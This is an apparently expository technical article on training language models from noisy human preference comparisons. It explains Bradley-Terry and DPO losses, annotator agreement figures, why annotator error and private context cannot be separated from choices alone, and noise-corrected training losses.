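# Training on noisy human judgements when annotator error and private context cannot be told apart

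## How human judgements become a training signal

Developers train a large language model to predict text, then adjust it so that people find its replies useful. Much of that adjustment relies on human judgements. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies from the model, a second model learns to predict which reply they will choose, and the developers then train the first model to produce replies that the second one scores highly. Comparisons are popular partly because they take little effort. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. An automatic checker can often replace the human for mathematics and code, but they consider human feedback still necessary wherever quality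 is subjective or depends on context.

Human judgements are noisy. When an annotator (a person whose judgements serve as training data) picks the reply that most others rejected, she may have made a mistake or had a reason that nobody wrote down. How a developer should use her judgement depends on which it was, and the developer usually can't tell from the data.

### From comparisons to scores

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. Customers had written about 80% of the prompts used to train the scoring model, so the contractors had to guess what a stranger wanted. OpenAI instructed them to infer the intent as best they could and to skip very unclear prompts.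 More recent projects often show just two replies. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues gave annotators three grades of preference in each direction ("slightly better", "better", "much better") and an option to reject both replies.

The second model in the pipeline is the reward model. It is typically a language model whose last layer the developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

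P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice, and the chance of choosing A rises towards 100% as its lead grows. Training then minimizes the log loss, which for one response is

−ln σ(r(chosen reply) − r(other reply))

This is small when the reward model gave the actual choice a high probability, and large when it was confident in the opposite.

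Now take 100 annotators who each judge the same pair once. Reply A is detailed and reply B is short. Seventy annotators choose A and thirty choose B. Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss over the 100 responses is

−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d))

At d = 0 this comes to about 0.69, and at d = 3, where the model would be 95% sure of A, to about 0.95. The minimum, about 0.61, is where σ(d) = 0.7, which means d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap stops there because the responses balance. Each one pushes the gap in its own direction with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. At 0.85, the seventy responses for A each push up with force 0.3 and the other thirty each push down with force 0.7, so both sides add up to 21. If all the responses had favored A, the gap would have grown without limit.

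Scores of 5 and 4.15 fit the responses exactly as well as 0.85 and 0, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores.

In real training, unlike in the example, nobody asks 100 people about every pair. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method to summaries, usually collected a single response per comparison in order to get through more comparisons. In such data, one annotator chooses a detailed reply in one pair and another chooses a short reply in a different pair, so the 70/30 split is still present but spread across many pairs. The reward model's gap for any particular pair reflects the mix of choices over all the pairs that it scores in a similar way.

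### Training without a separate reward model

In classic RLHF the developers now run reinforcement learning: the language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring replies, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A coefficient β sets the strength of that penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the middle step. Their argument starts from the known solution of the penalized problem. Write π_ref for the starting model and π for the trained one. At the optimum, the probability of a reply y is proportional to

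π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Turn this around and the score becomes β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two replies to the same prompt, that term drops out, and the log loss turns into

−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(other)/π_ref(other)] )

Every term in this expression is a probability that the language model itself can compute. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the expression over the recorded comparisons.

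DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the assumption about how people choose. In the running example, the expression inside σ settles at the same 0.85. If β is 0.1, the logarithms must differ by about 8.5, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by roughly 4,800 relative to the starting model. The trained model can therefore produce A rather than B almost every time, even though only a modest majority of annotators preferred A.

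### Why thirty people chose the short reply

The Bradley-Terry model explains the thirty dissenting annotators by assuming that all 100 share the same two scores and that some choose the lower-scored response by chance. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the same probability model applies whoever supplies the label. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that this treats differences among annotators as noise when they may be important disagreements. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites language-processing research, going back to at least 2015, that makes the same objection about labelled data in general.

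The thirty annotators who preferred the short reply may have made random errors. But they may also have been reading on a phone in a hurry, in which case the short reply was better for them, and the form did not record those circumstances. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses essentially this case to illustrate a task without a single correct preference, since a detailed answer that suits one user is too verbose for another.

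An error is a response that the annotator would withdraw on careful reflection, given the same information and aims. Random errors follow no pattern, as when an annotator misclicks or, at the end of a long session, loses track of which reply was on the left. Systematic errors go in the same direction across annotators or items. For example, people tend to favour a fluent, confident answer even when it is false. Casper and colleagues add that annotators who must pick text that satisfies a set of constraints drift towards evasive replies with little content. Private context is a fact, aim or value that gave the annotator a reason for the response but that the learner does not see. The hurried phone reader has private context, as does an annotator in Manchester who rejects a reply about quarterbacks because they took "football" in the prompt to mean soccer.

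These categories do not line up neatly with the two camps in the example. The error may sit with the majority. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists among its common sources of preference-data error that longer answers look more helpful, and if that is what happened here, many of the seventy would take their choice back on reflection while the thirty got it right. There is some evidence about how annotators read that makes this less far-fetched than it sounds. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse, and found that they disproportionately skipped the later parts of replies. Someone who chose the long reply may not have read the end of it. (Skipping can be reasonable too, when the opening already settles the matter.)

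The same circumstance can give an annotator a private reason for a judgement and make an error more likely. An annotator in a hurry, for example, has a good reason to want a short reply and is more likely to misread a long one.

### What the dataset keeps

Most of the information that could help separate annotator error from private context is lost before training starts. The basic record is a prompt, the chosen reply and the other reply. As de Langis and colleagues observe, most language datasets hold the final label and omit the process by which the annotator reached it. Even if the developer stored who the annotator was, what she was trying to do or how long she took, the training loss doesn't use that information. When each comparison has only one response, nobody can check whether an annotator would make the same choice twice. Researchers have instead checked consistency on similar prompts,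 and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in one large dataset, PRISM, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts.

Some datasets also keep information about the annotators or their reasons. PRISM includes demographic and cultural information about each of its 1,500 participants, who come from 75 countries, so that researchers can study how preferences differ. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per comparison, each with a justification of one or two sentences.

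They then filtered the responses. For each comparison, they kept the three responses that agreed most closely. If even those were more than two points apart, they discarded the comparison on the grounds that the task was overly subjective or that annotators had missed something important. The same rule therefore removes both error and disagreement between people with valid reasons to differ. In the running example, suppose five of the 100 annotators judge the pair by simply choosing A or B. At least three of the five must agree, so the three responses kept are always unanimous, for A about 84% of the time and for B otherwise. The filtered data would never show that the annotators were split.

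### How often annotators agree

The most common published measure of quality is how often two annotators make the same choice. Some projects report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, reports kappa before and after its quality checks. More recently, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had graduate students judge 720 items from a well-known Anthropic dataset, with two students per item, and *TaP* (2025) tested agreement on 300 pairs of replies. The figures from before 2025 are dated and describe annotators comparing the output of much weaker models.

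| Source | Date | Task | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 (history) | Better of two summaries | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 (history) | Ranking replies to varied prompts | 72.6% for annotators who supplied training data, 77.3% for a separate group |
| *HelpSteer2* | 2024 (history) | Rating the helpfulness of a reply | κ 0.465, then 0.706 after quality checks |
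| Dsouza and Kovatchev | January 2025 | Better of two replies, or no preference | 59%, κ 0.40; 81% if "no preference" counts as agreeing with anything |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2025 | Better of two replies, graded | κ 0.89, after filtering |
| *TaP* | June 2025 | Better of two replies | Close to 80% |

An agreement rate measures how often annotators give the same label, not how often they are wrong, so 72% agreement does not imply about 28% error. In the running example, two of the 100 annotators drawn at random agree about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whether the thirty made mistakes, the thirty were on their phones, or the seventy were swayed by length. Provably, a larger sample would not help distinguish these explanations. An average rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread over items. Agreement is 72% if every pair splits 83/17, but also if 44% of pairs are unanimous and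 the rest split 50/50, and these two datasets call for quite different treatment.

High agreement can also mislead, because annotators who all believe the same falsehood agree perfectly. In the *TaP* test, language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for humans, and the paper treats the models' labels as reliable partly because they agreed with people's. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that models agreed with each other more than people did, but interpreted this as a possible sign of bias and lack of diversity. Agreement alone cannot show whether the models' labels are reliable or reflect a shared bias.

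The training signal also depends on which annotators and annotations developers keep. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75%. *HelpSteer2* excluded roughly half of all annotations using a disagreement threshold, though its developers acknowledged that differences can come from individual preferences as well as from misunderstanding. A kappa calculated after such filtering partly reflects how much data the developers excluded.

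Careful annotators with the same instructions still disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported this among people who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, and attributed it to the lack of an unambiguous right answer, especially between similar texts. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, each student judged the same items twice, once by choosing between two replies and once by rating each reply separately. The two methods gave the same preference only 60% of the time. Most items that caused strong disagreement under one method did not do so under the other, so much of the disagreement came from how the researchers asked the question.

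*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports that its researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, and about 95% of the time in cases they had talked over. In those conversations, one person may have noticed a slip, told the other something about the post that he had missed, or just given in.

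## Why the data cannot separate error from private context

In the running example, seventy of 100 annotators chose the detailed reply A and thirty chose the short reply B. Suppose that A is better for people in ordinary circumstances, but that a share c of the annotators have private context that makes B better for them, such as reading on a phone in a hurry. Suppose also that everyone, with or without private context, picks the wrong reply for them with probability ε. Responses for B then come from annotators with private context who chose correctly, a share c(1 − ε), and from the others who erred, a share (1 − c)ε. Adding the two gives

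share choosing B = ε + c − 2εc

The developer knows that this share is 0.3 and has to get two unknowns out of it. Many combinations fit.

| ε | c | What happened | Errors among the thirty responses for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | A was better for everyone, and thirty annotators slipped | All |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | A quarter had private context, and a tenth of all annotators slipped | A quarter |
| 0 | 0.3 | Thirty annotators had private context, and nobody slipped | None |

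An assistant that always gives the detailed reply serves everyone if the top row is true, but fails three users in ten if the bottom row is true. In the second case, it would do better to ask how much detail the user wants. The formula also allows for a mistaken majority. If B was better for all 100 and length misled 70 of them, then ε = 0.7 and c = 1, which again gives 30%.

Hiring more annotators of the same kind doesn't help, because extra responses only make the estimate of the 30% more precise, and every row of the table gives the same 30%. The margin of error is about nine points either way with 100 responses and about one point with 10,000. A developer who starts out thinking the top row is twice as likely as the bottom one should still think so after a million responses.

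Data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of the data would fix its value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this standard to comparisons by calling a model of how people choose identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive dataset contains enough information to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. By this standard, single responses to one pair identify the 30% but neither ε nor c.

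Other pairs help only if we make a further assumption, for example that annotators err at the same rate on every pair, and less than half the time. Then if just 5% dissent on some other pair, ε can be at most 5%, and at least 26 of the thirty who chose B had a reason. But people surely make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize models that give each annotator one fixed "rationality" number, since the same person may be very reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others.

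### One formula, two explanations

The Bradley-Terry model is usually read to assume that dissent is due to chance. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) describes this view, that people are noisy but unbiased, as the common assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Economists get the same formula from the opposite assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer what people want from what they do. The economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random only because the analyst doesn't see everything they see. Each option has a shared value plus a private term known only to the chooser. If the private terms follow an extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing A is again σ(r(A) − r(B)).

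The score gap of 0.85 in the running example could mean that A is better for everyone and 30% of annotators misjudged it, or that A is better on average and 30% had private reasons strong enough to outweigh its lead. The training loss is the same in both cases.

The problem also arises without the logistic formula. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop the formula and consider what could be learned from anonymous forced choices under any model. They add a possibility missing from the table above: some annotators have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. In the running example, sixty annotators could have been indifferent and split evenly, while the other forty all preferred A. That would also produce seventy responses for A and thirty for B, but the thirty responses for B would be neither errors nor signs of a preference.

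Saravanan and colleagues prove that such data determine nothing about the disagreement except the overall lean towards A or B. They also prove that if two explanations predict the same choices, any test that uses only those choices will be wrong at least half the time under one of them, so no such test can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

### Every reward fits every behaviour

The developer gets stuck because there are two unknowns and only one number. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even watching people in many more situations would not separate what they want from where they go wrong.

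They describe a person with two components. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. The observed behaviour π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, is the result of applying one to the other:

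p(R) = π

An annotator's situation is a pair of replies together with everything about her circumstances, and her action is her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner fully knows the policy π, so it can already predict every choice. It still has to split π into a planner and a reward.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Without limits on the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. An annotator who always picks the accurate reply might want accuracy and recognise it reliably, or might want falsehood and consistently mistake accurate replies for false ones.

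Three pairs of planner and reward are especially easy to construct from the behaviour alone. The paper calls them degenerate.

- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** The annotator wants nothing and produces π regardless. Her responses carry no information about what is good.
- **Greedy planner, reward copied from behaviour.** The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wanted to give exactly the responses that she gave.
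- **The double negation.** The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She does the opposite of what she wants every time, and so ends up with the same behaviour.

The first two pairs are extreme versions of policies that developers might consider. A developer who treats responses as pure noise adopts the indifferent planner, and one who treats every response as valid adopts the greedy planner. Treating every response as valid still leaves open how to combine valid responses that conflict, since comparisons alone do not determine which reply has the higher average utility. Both pairs fit all the data perfectly, and so does any mixture that uses one for some situations and the other for the rest. A developer who trusts responses that agree with the majority and discards the others is, in effect, choosing such a mixture.

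The double negation is present in the table of ε and c, because replacing ε with 1 − ε and c with 1 − c leaves the share choosing B unchanged. The bottom row becomes ε = 1 and c = 0.7, which means that seventy annotators needed the short reply and all 100 chose the wrong one. Nobody would believe that. But the top row becomes ε = 0.7 and c = 1, the case where length misled seventy people, and many researchers would take that seriously.

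Armstrong and Mindermann also give a poker example in which opposite aims produce the same ordinary action. Alice holds a full house, and Bob has been betting as if he had a better hand. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he has the stronger hand. The reward functions for these two aims are exact negatives of each other on this hand.

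### Why simpler explanations do not win

When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann formalize this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. One might hope that the true planner and reward have a shorter description than the degenerate pairs.

The argument that simplicity does not rule out the degenerate pairs starts with the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour. A short instruction applies that planner to that reward and gives the policy π. A few more short instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs only "reward 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0" and "pick the action with the highest reward". Each degenerate pair therefore has a description at most slightly longer than that of the simplest pair. Reversing both the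 planner and the reward of the true pair, whatever it is, likewise takes only two minus signs, so comparing pairs by simplicity can hardly distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

(This depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name, but they would need to know the true pair first.)

They prove this for languages that can express the basic operations briefly, but they only conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They support the conjecture by pointing to how detailed human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include facts like this for every bias. They add that people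 from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that thousands of years of work on rationality have produced no simple recipe.

One can accept all of this without accepting the conjecture. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that generates it may well use something like real aims and real biases. The true pair would then be complex but still the simplest explanation available. The argument from detail shows that the true pair is long, but it needs to show that something else is shorter. One could also make a parallel argument against physics, where "the laws of nature are a list of everything that happens" is a degenerate theory of the same sort, and few physicists worry about it.

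But this objection applies only to the conjecture. Even if the true pair is the simplest, the degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex, and the true pair's negation is closer still. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest when the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them.

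### How bad a wrong guess can be

A cautious developer might stop looking for the true reward and choose a policy that does tolerably under every candidate reward, but there is a limit to how well this can work. Regret is the difference between the value of the best available policy and the value of the one chosen. Suppose the right reply is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, and the developer has no idea whether A or B is right. Always giving A has a regret of 0 if A is right and 2 if B is. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 either way. No policy can have a worst-case expected regret below 1, half the maximum of 2.

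*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves this in general for a learner whose observed reward signal may be wrong in any way. The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. A policy's regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results, so at least one regret is half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the bound to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour.

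The bound is for the worst case over all reward functions, including ones that no human has ever had, so it doesn't mean that a model trained on human judgements will be half as bad as possible.

### What the argument leaves open

The assumption that the learner knows the behaviour completely is generous. Real learners know far less, so relaxing it would only make matters worse. The assumption that matters is that planners have no limits. Any function from rewards to behaviour counts, including ones that no brain could implement. This is why the first theorem is so easy to prove, a point made in the paper.

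So the theorem allows some explanations to be more plausible than others, but the difference has to come from something other than the behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's motives and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour alone. They call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational "normative assumptions". In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) complains that readers keep treating the result either as irrelevant or as a claim that nobody can know anything, and he rejects both readings.

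Nearly everyone would accept the normative assumption that people choose what is better for them more often than not, which means ε is below 0.5. This rules out annotators who always do the opposite of what they want. It also rules out the case where length misled the majority, because the two cases differ only in their numbers. But it doesn't help us choose between the three rows of the table, where most of the practical disagreement lies.

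### Adding assumptions

An assumption that fixed the planner would be enough, provided that the planner responds to the reward at all. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses this in terms of information: the planner and reward together contain strictly more of it than the behaviour, but someone who knew the behaviour and the planner could deduce the reward. In the running example, a known error rate turns the formula around:

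c = (0.3 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, c must be 0.25.

Economists have looked for ways to get such knowledge without simply declaring it. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), begin with their own impossibility result, that any behaviour, combined with any claim about what makes the person better off, is consistent with perfect rationality. Well-being may depend on the options available as well as the one chosen, and choices from one set of options can't show how the person would feel about a different set. An annotator, for example, compares two replies side by side, whereas a user typically gets one. Kőszegi and Rabin then argue that modest assumptions make it possible to infer preferences and mistakes together.

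Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, illustrate the method with a person betting on a fair coin. After six heads in a row, she accepts worse odds to bet on tails, and after six tails she does the same for heads. If we assume only that her liking for money doesn't depend on coin flips, she must falsely believe that tails is "due" after a run of heads. After six heads, she also asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and she reverses this after six tails. She asks for blueberries in the outcome she thinks more likely, so she prefers blueberries. If the economists had treated her bets as a taste for betting on change rather than a mistake, they could not have inferred which berry she prefers.

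A developer could do something similar by mixing in pairs where one reply contains a wrong sum. If 10% of annotators choose that reply, and nobody has a private reason to want it, then ε is 0.1 on those pairs. To get c = 0.25 in the running example, the developer must also assume that people misjudge length and detail as often as they misjudge arithmetic, which is much harder to defend.

Different reasonable assumptions can also lead to different verdicts. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments on risky decisions to compare three ways of identifying choices that people could improve. The first identifies them by specific misconceptions, the second by people's confidence in their choices, and the third by whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is objectively a mistake. The methods identified different choices and had conflicting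 implications for which attitudes to risk were legitimate.

Defining error as a response that the annotator would withdraw on careful reflection is itself a normative assumption, but researchers can test it on people. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then let them reconsider any choices that broke the rules they had selected. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on such self-assessment, because details as trivial as question order can change how people judge their own values. They cite an older experiment in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after researchers argued for one answer to a decision puzzle.

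### What is missing and what is impossible

Some of the ambiguity arises because annotation forms leave information out. If the developer had recorded who was using a phone, that part of the private context would be an ordinary input to the model. A "no preference" button would reveal the sixty indifferent annotators, if they existed, and showing people the same pair again would help distinguish momentary slips from stable differences. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule for deciding whether to average disagreement away, personalize or ask for more information stayed near chance with 512 forced choices per pair, but became reliable once they added repeated questions and an option to abstain. They generated the data from their own model, so the result confirms the mathematics but is little evidence of how real annotators behave.

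Even richer records don't show why annotators consistently differ. Saravanan and colleagues say a stable difference may reflect real differences in values or a nuisance, such as annotators reading the task differently. Someone who overrates long replies will probably overrate the same one next week, so a repeated judgement can still be an error. Similarly, people reading on phones might prefer B because they need something different or because they misread. Later outcomes can sometimes expose mistakes, as in research on judges' decisions, but only if we assume what the decision-maker was trying to achieve.

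Annotators' written reasons don't automatically resolve this ambiguity because, as Armstrong argues, a written reason is also behaviour. A learner can treat it as one more thing the person does, much as a sensible listener treats a dishonest politician's speech. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for a learner to start reading psychology papers, novels and people's own explanations roughly as humans do. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and neither more text nor a smarter algorithm fixes this. Which scenario is closer to the truth is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle. Either way, a developer can rely on a note reading "I was in a hurry" to explain why an annotator chose the short reply only if annotators mostly know their reasons and report them honestly.

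## Correcting or removing responses presumed wrong

A developer can't determine the error rate from the data, but many methods for training on noisy preferences assume one or have a model guess which responses are wrong. They then treat the responses presumed wrong as label noise, meaning recorded labels that differ from the correct ones. Label noise can make the trained model worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a 10% increase in flipped labels lowered the trained model's win rate by 30%.

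### Undoing an assumed error rate

The simplest assumption is that every recorded preference has the same probability ε, the flip rate, of being the reverse of the true one. If t is the share of annotators who truly prefer A, the formula behind the earlier table of ε and c becomes

observed share = ε + (1 − 2ε)t

A developer who picks a value for ε can then solve for the true share:

t = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

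In the running example, 70% of responses favour A. If the error rate ε is 0.2, the estimated true share is 83%, and if ε is 0.3, it is 100%.

Training works on single responses, so the correction has to go into the loss. Write L(A) for the ordinary log loss when the recorded choice is A, and L(B) when it is B. We want corrected losses K(A) and K(B) that average out, over random flips, to the ordinary loss on the true preference:

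(1 − ε)K(A) + εK(B) = L(A), if the annotator truly preferred A

(1 − ε)K(B) + εK(A) = L(B), if she truly preferred B

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. K(B) drops out, leaving (1 − 2ε)K(A) = (1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B). The same holds with A and B swapped, so for any response

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, other) − ε L(other, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive this loss slightly differently and use it in place of the usual DPO loss.

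The correction adds a constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), to the force with which each response pushes the score gap. At ε = 0.2 the constant is one third. Since every response gets the same addition, the seventy gain more in total than the thirty, and the two sides now balance at 83%.

Label smoothing, which practitioners tried first, goes the other way. It adds the second term instead of subtracting it:

(1 − ε) L(chosen, other) + ε L(other, chosen)

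Label smoothing reduces each response's push on the model by ε and reverses it once the model gives the recorded choice a probability above 1 − ε, so the model ends up less sure of A than the annotators were. In effect, smoothing applies the flip formula a second time, while the correction inverts it. Smoothing is a sensible guard against overconfidence when most pairs have only one response, but it doesn't recover the true share.

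| Assumed ε | Share for A after correction | Share for A after label smoothing | Responses needed for the same precision after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 75% | 66% | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 83% | 62% | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 100% | 58% | 6.3× |

The last column shows how much precision the correction loses. Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies chance variation along with the signal, so the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². With 100 responses, the margin of error rises from about nine points to 15 at ε = 0.2 and 22 at ε = 0.3. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a similar result for a whole trained policy, assuming that its log probabilities are linear in a set of features and that the starting model's replies cover those features well. Their error bound grows with 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so ε = 0.3 again requires about six times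 as much data. At ε = 0.5 the responses are random, and no amount of data is enough.

### What the correction does to the minority

With an assumed error rate of ε = 0.3, the reward model learns that everyone prefers the detailed reply, and the gap between the two replies' scores grows without limit. This is correct if the thirty annotators who preferred the other reply made a mistake. If they preferred it because they were reading on their phones, the developer's choice of 0.3 rather than 0 has removed the only evidence of their needs.

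Chowdhury and colleagues assume ε is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held back from training. For a single pair, this can't work if the held-back responses come from the same annotators. A true share of 70% with no flips and a true share of 83% with ε = 0.2 would both lead to about 70% of new responses favouring A. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) lists the method among those that need a clean validation set. Someone then has to decide which responses count as clean, which again requires telling annotator error from private context.

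A dataset with many pairs puts some limits on ε, since easy pairs with little dissent rule out a high uniform rate. But even at a lower rate, for any ε below 0.5, the correction keeps the majority choice and makes the model more confident in it. If length misled the 70% of annotators who chose a response, the correction at ε = 0.2 raises the model's probability for that mistaken choice from 70% to 83%.

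### Right on average, unknown in each case

Suppose ε = 0.2 is correct. Then about 83 of the 100 annotators truly preferred A and 17 preferred B. A fifth of each group gave the opposite response, so about 17 who preferred A chose B, and about three who preferred B chose A. The thirty responses for B are therefore roughly 17 errors and 13 genuine preferences. The corrected loss gets the total right, but it does not identify which 17 of the thirty are errors.

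In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this a "lottery of mistakes". They define regret as a mismatch between the mistakes a model appears to make, judged from the noisy labels, and the ones it really makes. They prove that the expected regret on an item equals the probability that its label flipped, given everything recorded about the item. In the running example, that is about 56% for each response for B and 5% for each response for A. No choice of training loss removes this regret, so a developer can only abstain from some predictions or obtain better labels.

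One of their examples is a screening test for a disease that affects 10% of patients. If the test misses a tenth of the cases, just 1% of all results are wrong, but every patient with a negative result has reason to doubt it.

They also prove that a classifier trained with a corrected loss of this type behaves as if the most likely outcome had occurred for every label. In the running example, the most likely guess is that all thirty responses for B are errors and all seventy for A are correct. That guess would be wrong for about 17 responses, 13 of them genuine preferences for the short reply. As a dataset grows, the chance that the guessed pattern of flips matches the real one falls to zero.

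An accurate average may be enough for training a single policy that suits most people, but it isn't enough for deleting responses or deciding which annotators do good work. Fujisawa and colleagues propose judging annotators as one use of mislabel detection. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest measuring the uncertainty instead, by drawing many plausible versions of the clean dataset, training a model on each, and flagging the items those models most often get wrong. But the plausible versions come from an assumed noise model, so a wrong ε would flag the wrong items.

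### Errors that depend on the pair

Error rates differ from pair to pair, so newer methods let ε vary. Xu and colleagues divide annotation into two stages. The annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then something external, such as a distraction, may flip it. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice and ε the flip rate for that pair, the loss is

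−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

For a known ε of 0.2, this settles at the same 83% as before. Their flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) estimates ε for each pair with a logistic regression on the lengths of the two replies, how improbable they are under the language model, and the gap between their scores. Training alternates between the regression and the language model. When the estimated ε for a pair rises above 0.5, training pushes the model towards the reply the annotator did not choose, so this method can overturn a majority.

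However, it can't distinguish the thirty from the seventy, because the features ignore which reply the annotator picked and all 100 responses to the pair get the same flip rate. The features are also poor at separating error from private context. A large difference in length makes misreading more likely, but it also gives an annotator on a phone a reason to dissent. The proof that the regression converges to the right answer assumes that the model already has the true preference probabilities, which are what is in dispute.

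Xu and colleagues tested the method by reversing some labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, and checking how often the trained model agreed with unaltered test labels. The results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, were as follows.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
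| Corrected loss, one ε for all pairs | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

With added flips, FA-DPO loses little accuracy, while the uniform correction falls to 40%, below chance. But the flips followed a logistic rule on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses. When the researchers restricted the method to length features to make the match less perfect, its estimated flip probabilities still had a correlation of 0.935 with the real ones. The gain is less clear when the only noise is what the dataset already contained. Accuracy was almost five points higher than with ordinary DPO, but the win rate according to another language model was 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO.

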